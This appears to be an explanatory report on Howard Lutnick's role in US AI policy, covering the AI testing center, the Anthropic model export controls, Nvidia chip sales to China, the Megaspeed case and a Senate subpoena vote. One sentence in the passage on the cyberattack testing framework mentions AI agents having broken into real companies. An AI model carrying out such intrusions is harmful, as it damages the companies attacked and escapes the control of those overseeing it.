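Accounts differ on how much of the decision was Lutnick's. He signed the letter, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that it restored his standing after a period when officials thought he went off message on television and lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," one senior official said. At that month's G7 summit, he led talks on giving other countries access to advanced models. But Transformer describes a struggle among people close to Trump in which Lutnick seems to have mattered less than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

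Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers usually use that word for whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Lutnick applied it to the interests of a state, which is closer to a test of loyalty. His formal reason for withdrawing the controls was narrower. He cited a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks," the danger that a product ends up with the wrong user, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and address them, DW reported.

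### An acting director and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted him, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had resigned, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as the center's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

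The White House finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order required. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that officials had met their deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The framework tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. On September 10 CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it, so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were demanding. The White House appears to have decided to withhold the text, and Lutnick's part in that decision is unknown.

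### Super Intelligence

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers official documents and communications. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the order also applies the word to ordinary software. By the following afternoon, NIST had renamed its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

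At about the same time, CAISI became CAISSI, adding the new term to its full name. The new name follows from Trump's order, but it is not known whether Lutnick, NIST or the White House chose it. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came with no known change in the center's duties.

Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In October he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on the technology. Both decisions put coordination of AI policy outside Lutnick's department.

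### Who runs the center now

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the same report, the Commerce official said, apparently in reply, that Lutnick had invited the two men in six months earlier. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick offered to share control and the arrangement then worked badly.

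In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It is not known who made the request. Formally, the center was still part of NIST and therefore under Lutnick.

Critics worry that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. That worry is reasonable, because in 2026 the White House stopped the center's reports and, according to the Post, removed a director over his former employer. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but a change would be hard to detect while the reports are unpublished. Commerce was also not an obviously neutral place for the center, because the department's main mission is economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center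 to another department for that reason.

Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center the prominence and money it needs. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year federal loan, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply British funding of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

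Despite White House attention, the center's budget had not visibly grown by November, and a lasting increase would require Congress to act. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's duties into law, making the center harder for any administration to sideline. The bill's supporters wanted to authorize much more money, but a House rule limited the amount to $20 million.

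## What has he done about AI chips, and why does the Senate want his testimony?

The testing center's budget is tiny compared with the $39 billion the CHIPS Act gave Lutnick's department to subsidize semiconductor factories. The department also controls exports of the chips that AI runs on, through BIS.

### The stake in Intel

The Biden administration had already promised most of the CHIPS Act money when Lutnick took office, and planned to pay companies as they reached construction milestones. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that some of the grants were too generous and that he was renegotiating them. His model was TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which had raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion without getting a larger grant.

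In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, when the market price was nearly $25. All of the money had already been awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of its CHIPS Act grant, and the other $3.2 billion came from an earlier award for making secure chips for the military.

Lutnick argued that Biden had been giving Intel money for nothing and that taxpayers should get equity in return. He said the government would not use its shares to run Intel, and the deal gives the government no board seat. Republican senator Rand Paul called the purchase a step toward socialism. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a shareholder could hurt its foreign sales, which bring in about three-quarters of its revenue.

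A more practical objection is that Commerce dropped the construction milestones attached to the grant, which gives it less power to make Intel build the factories the grant was for. The public does gain if Intel's share price rises. But the government now owns part of Intel while BIS decides what Intel's competitors may export.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

Biden's last rule on AI chip exports, issued in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries faced caps, partly to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through those countries. Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, was in the capped group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it.

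BIS promised a replacement, but Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* later reported that the administration was still weighing one. It also reported that staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and slower reviews had cut the number of licenses BIS processed by about a quarter. Some countries have meanwhile received their own terms. In July 2026, BIS let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive AI chips there without a license, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

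The administration loosened its chip policy on China in two steps. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it let sales resume. Lutnick said on CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In a letter that month, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) asked why the government was removing controls it had justified on national security grounds three months earlier.

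Lutnick's argument about the fourth-best chip does not cover the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, sets the terms. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such sales. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 on an official measure of processing power and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

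The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including any who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment. BIS still presumes it will refuse sales to Chinese-owned firms operating outside China.

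The testing requirement also raises money. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on these chips when companies import them for re-export. As *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes, chips made in Taiwan would presumably incur the tariff when they entered the United States for laboratory testing.

Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), lawmakers objected that Trump's decision came only hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China. At a hearing in February 2026, Lutnick said the license terms were very detailed and that Nvidia "must live with" them. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits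 on how they used the chips, he deferred to Trump, according to the Air Freight News report *Nvidia must live with guardrails*.

In March, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia, citing a recent indictment involving the server maker Super Micro Computer. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) quotes their complaint that BIS could not rely on executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome." In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, the senators argued that if chips meant for Southeast Asia were reaching China, exporters could not plausibly control how chips shipped directly to China were used. This is a serious problem for the H200 rule, which depends heavily on what exporters certify and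 how well Chinese buyers screen their customers.

BIS has since tightened related rules. On May 31 it clarified that license requirements apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). None of its announcements through mid-November changed the H200 terms.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

License rules work only if buyers are honest about where the chips are going. The government puts foreign companies it distrusts on Commerce's Entity List. Those companies may not receive controlled American technology without a license, which BIS generally presumes it will refuse.

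Commerce leads the committee that decides which companies to add. The other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the committee consults the Treasury when appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but the listing takes effect only when BIS publishes it, so Commerce can delay a decision the other departments have already made.

Commerce may have done this repeatedly. In June 2026, MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* cited unnamed sources who said the committee had approved listings that remained unpublished. The list had not changed since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. In November, Axios checked the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, and found that Commerce had not added a company to the list in more than a year.

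The gap began around the time of a trade truce with China. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce. A general wish to avoid provoking Beijing is therefore a plausible reason for the freeze, which affected many companies that had nothing to do with Nvidia.

### The Megaspeed case

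Commerce agents began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, under Biden. The company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and the agents suspected it was diverting them to China. The Information has reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China over two years (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). The Justice Department is investigating. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, and Megaspeed has said it follows the export rules.

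According to a New York Times report that Tian recounts, Commerce paused its inquiry in 2025, soon after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents directly, citing Kessler's permission. The timing suggests that the email caused the pause but does not prove it. The trade truce is a weaker explanation here than for the Entity List, because a quiet investigation is much less likely to offend Beijing than a public blacklisting.

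In October 2025 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick urging a closer investigation of Megaspeed. Unnamed sources told Axios that White House and intelligence officials also began pressing Lutnick and his advisers that fall, but that he spent the following year "undoing" other officials' efforts against the company because he feared escalating the trade war.

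In May 2026, before a trip to China, Lutnick reportedly received a highly classified memo overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Tian, citing the Times, writes that the memo concluded that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a Megaspeed executive to gather intelligence on American AI chips and on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to whom she had grown close. The memo is not public. If these accounts are accurate, Lutnick had a specific warning about Megaspeed six months before the case became a scandal, and Commerce still did not list the company.

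The dispute became public in November. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House Situation Room meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The sources said Lutnick replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." "This is false," a Commerce Department spokesperson said. "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." In a second report, also based on unnamed sources, Axios said Trump had approved action on Nvidia's chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled.

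The New York Times described a similar disagreement over a $7 billion deal by Oracle, the American cloud company, to lease chips to China's Tencent. When officials asked Oracle to cancel, Kessler reportedly said that Lutnick objected because it would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he did not understand the rush. He also argued to White House officials that new restrictions would inflame the trade war, and insisted on discussing them with Trump. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026) quotes the Times as reporting that such clashes had led others in the administration and Congress to accuse Commerce of being "too cozy" with Nvidia.

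Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with the Megaspeed executive. The same day, Reuters' *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick's job was in question. Trump publicly defended Lutnick.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen," according to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. Asked about the Situation Room, he said only that officials don't repeat conversations held there. Bessent had beaten Lutnick to the Treasury job and has an interest in blaming him, but his remark is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because he made it under his own name and it fits both the committee's procedure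 and the lack of new listings.

Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by remotely using advanced chips in other countries' data centers. In its news listing, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is highly unusual for a department to say this about its own regulation, and it suggests that Lutnick had lost control of at least part of chip policy.

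Huang returned on November 23. Days earlier, Nvidia's board had rejected his offer to come back, but it voted unanimously to reinstate him after Trump called for it. Trump said officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in having him back, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Congress continued its investigations. Prosecutors in the criminal smuggling cases are treating Nvidia as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

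### The claims about stalled investigations

On December 3 the accusations widened beyond one company, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because their cases had stalled. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips allegedly reaching China had almost stopped in 2025, and investigators blamed interference by Lutnick and others. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false," according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge* (2026).

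Some of the department's record supports him. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials about $252 million, its second-largest penalty ever, for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China. In April Lutnick asked Congress for nearly $152 million to add 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support staff. He called BIS "the frontline" against Chinese efforts to get American chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But neither the fine nor the request resolves the specific claim about Nvidia, because the Applied Materials shipments were made in 2021 and 2022, and extra agents would not help if their superiors were stopping cases.

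Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, faced three days of questioning in Congress that week. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had testified that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim also said Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but sharing the drafts could have given Chinese buyers time to prepare for the restrictions.

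### The subpoena vote

In mid-November, Lutnick agreed to testify voluntarily to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, but he backed out on December 1. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear. Bragg (2026) reported in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* that Scott also told the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and said he would summon Kessler.

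John Kennedy, another Republican on the committee, said he would vote for a subpoena. He said there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls. Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, noted that Kennedy had presented no specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China.

After talks with Scott and pressure from the White House, Lutnick agreed on December 2 to a public hearing on December 17. "I have nothing to hide," he wrote on X. Republican senator Thom Tillis wanted a guarantee, and told the committee the next day that Lutnick had "reneged and then re-upped" (Shalev, 2026, *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*).

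The committee approved Tillis's motion by voice vote, with no audible opposition. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) explained in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that the motion lets Scott issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says It’s ‘Insulting’ Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026), Trump called the vote "insulting" on December 4 because Lutnick had already said he would be there, but added, "Let them issue the subpoena."
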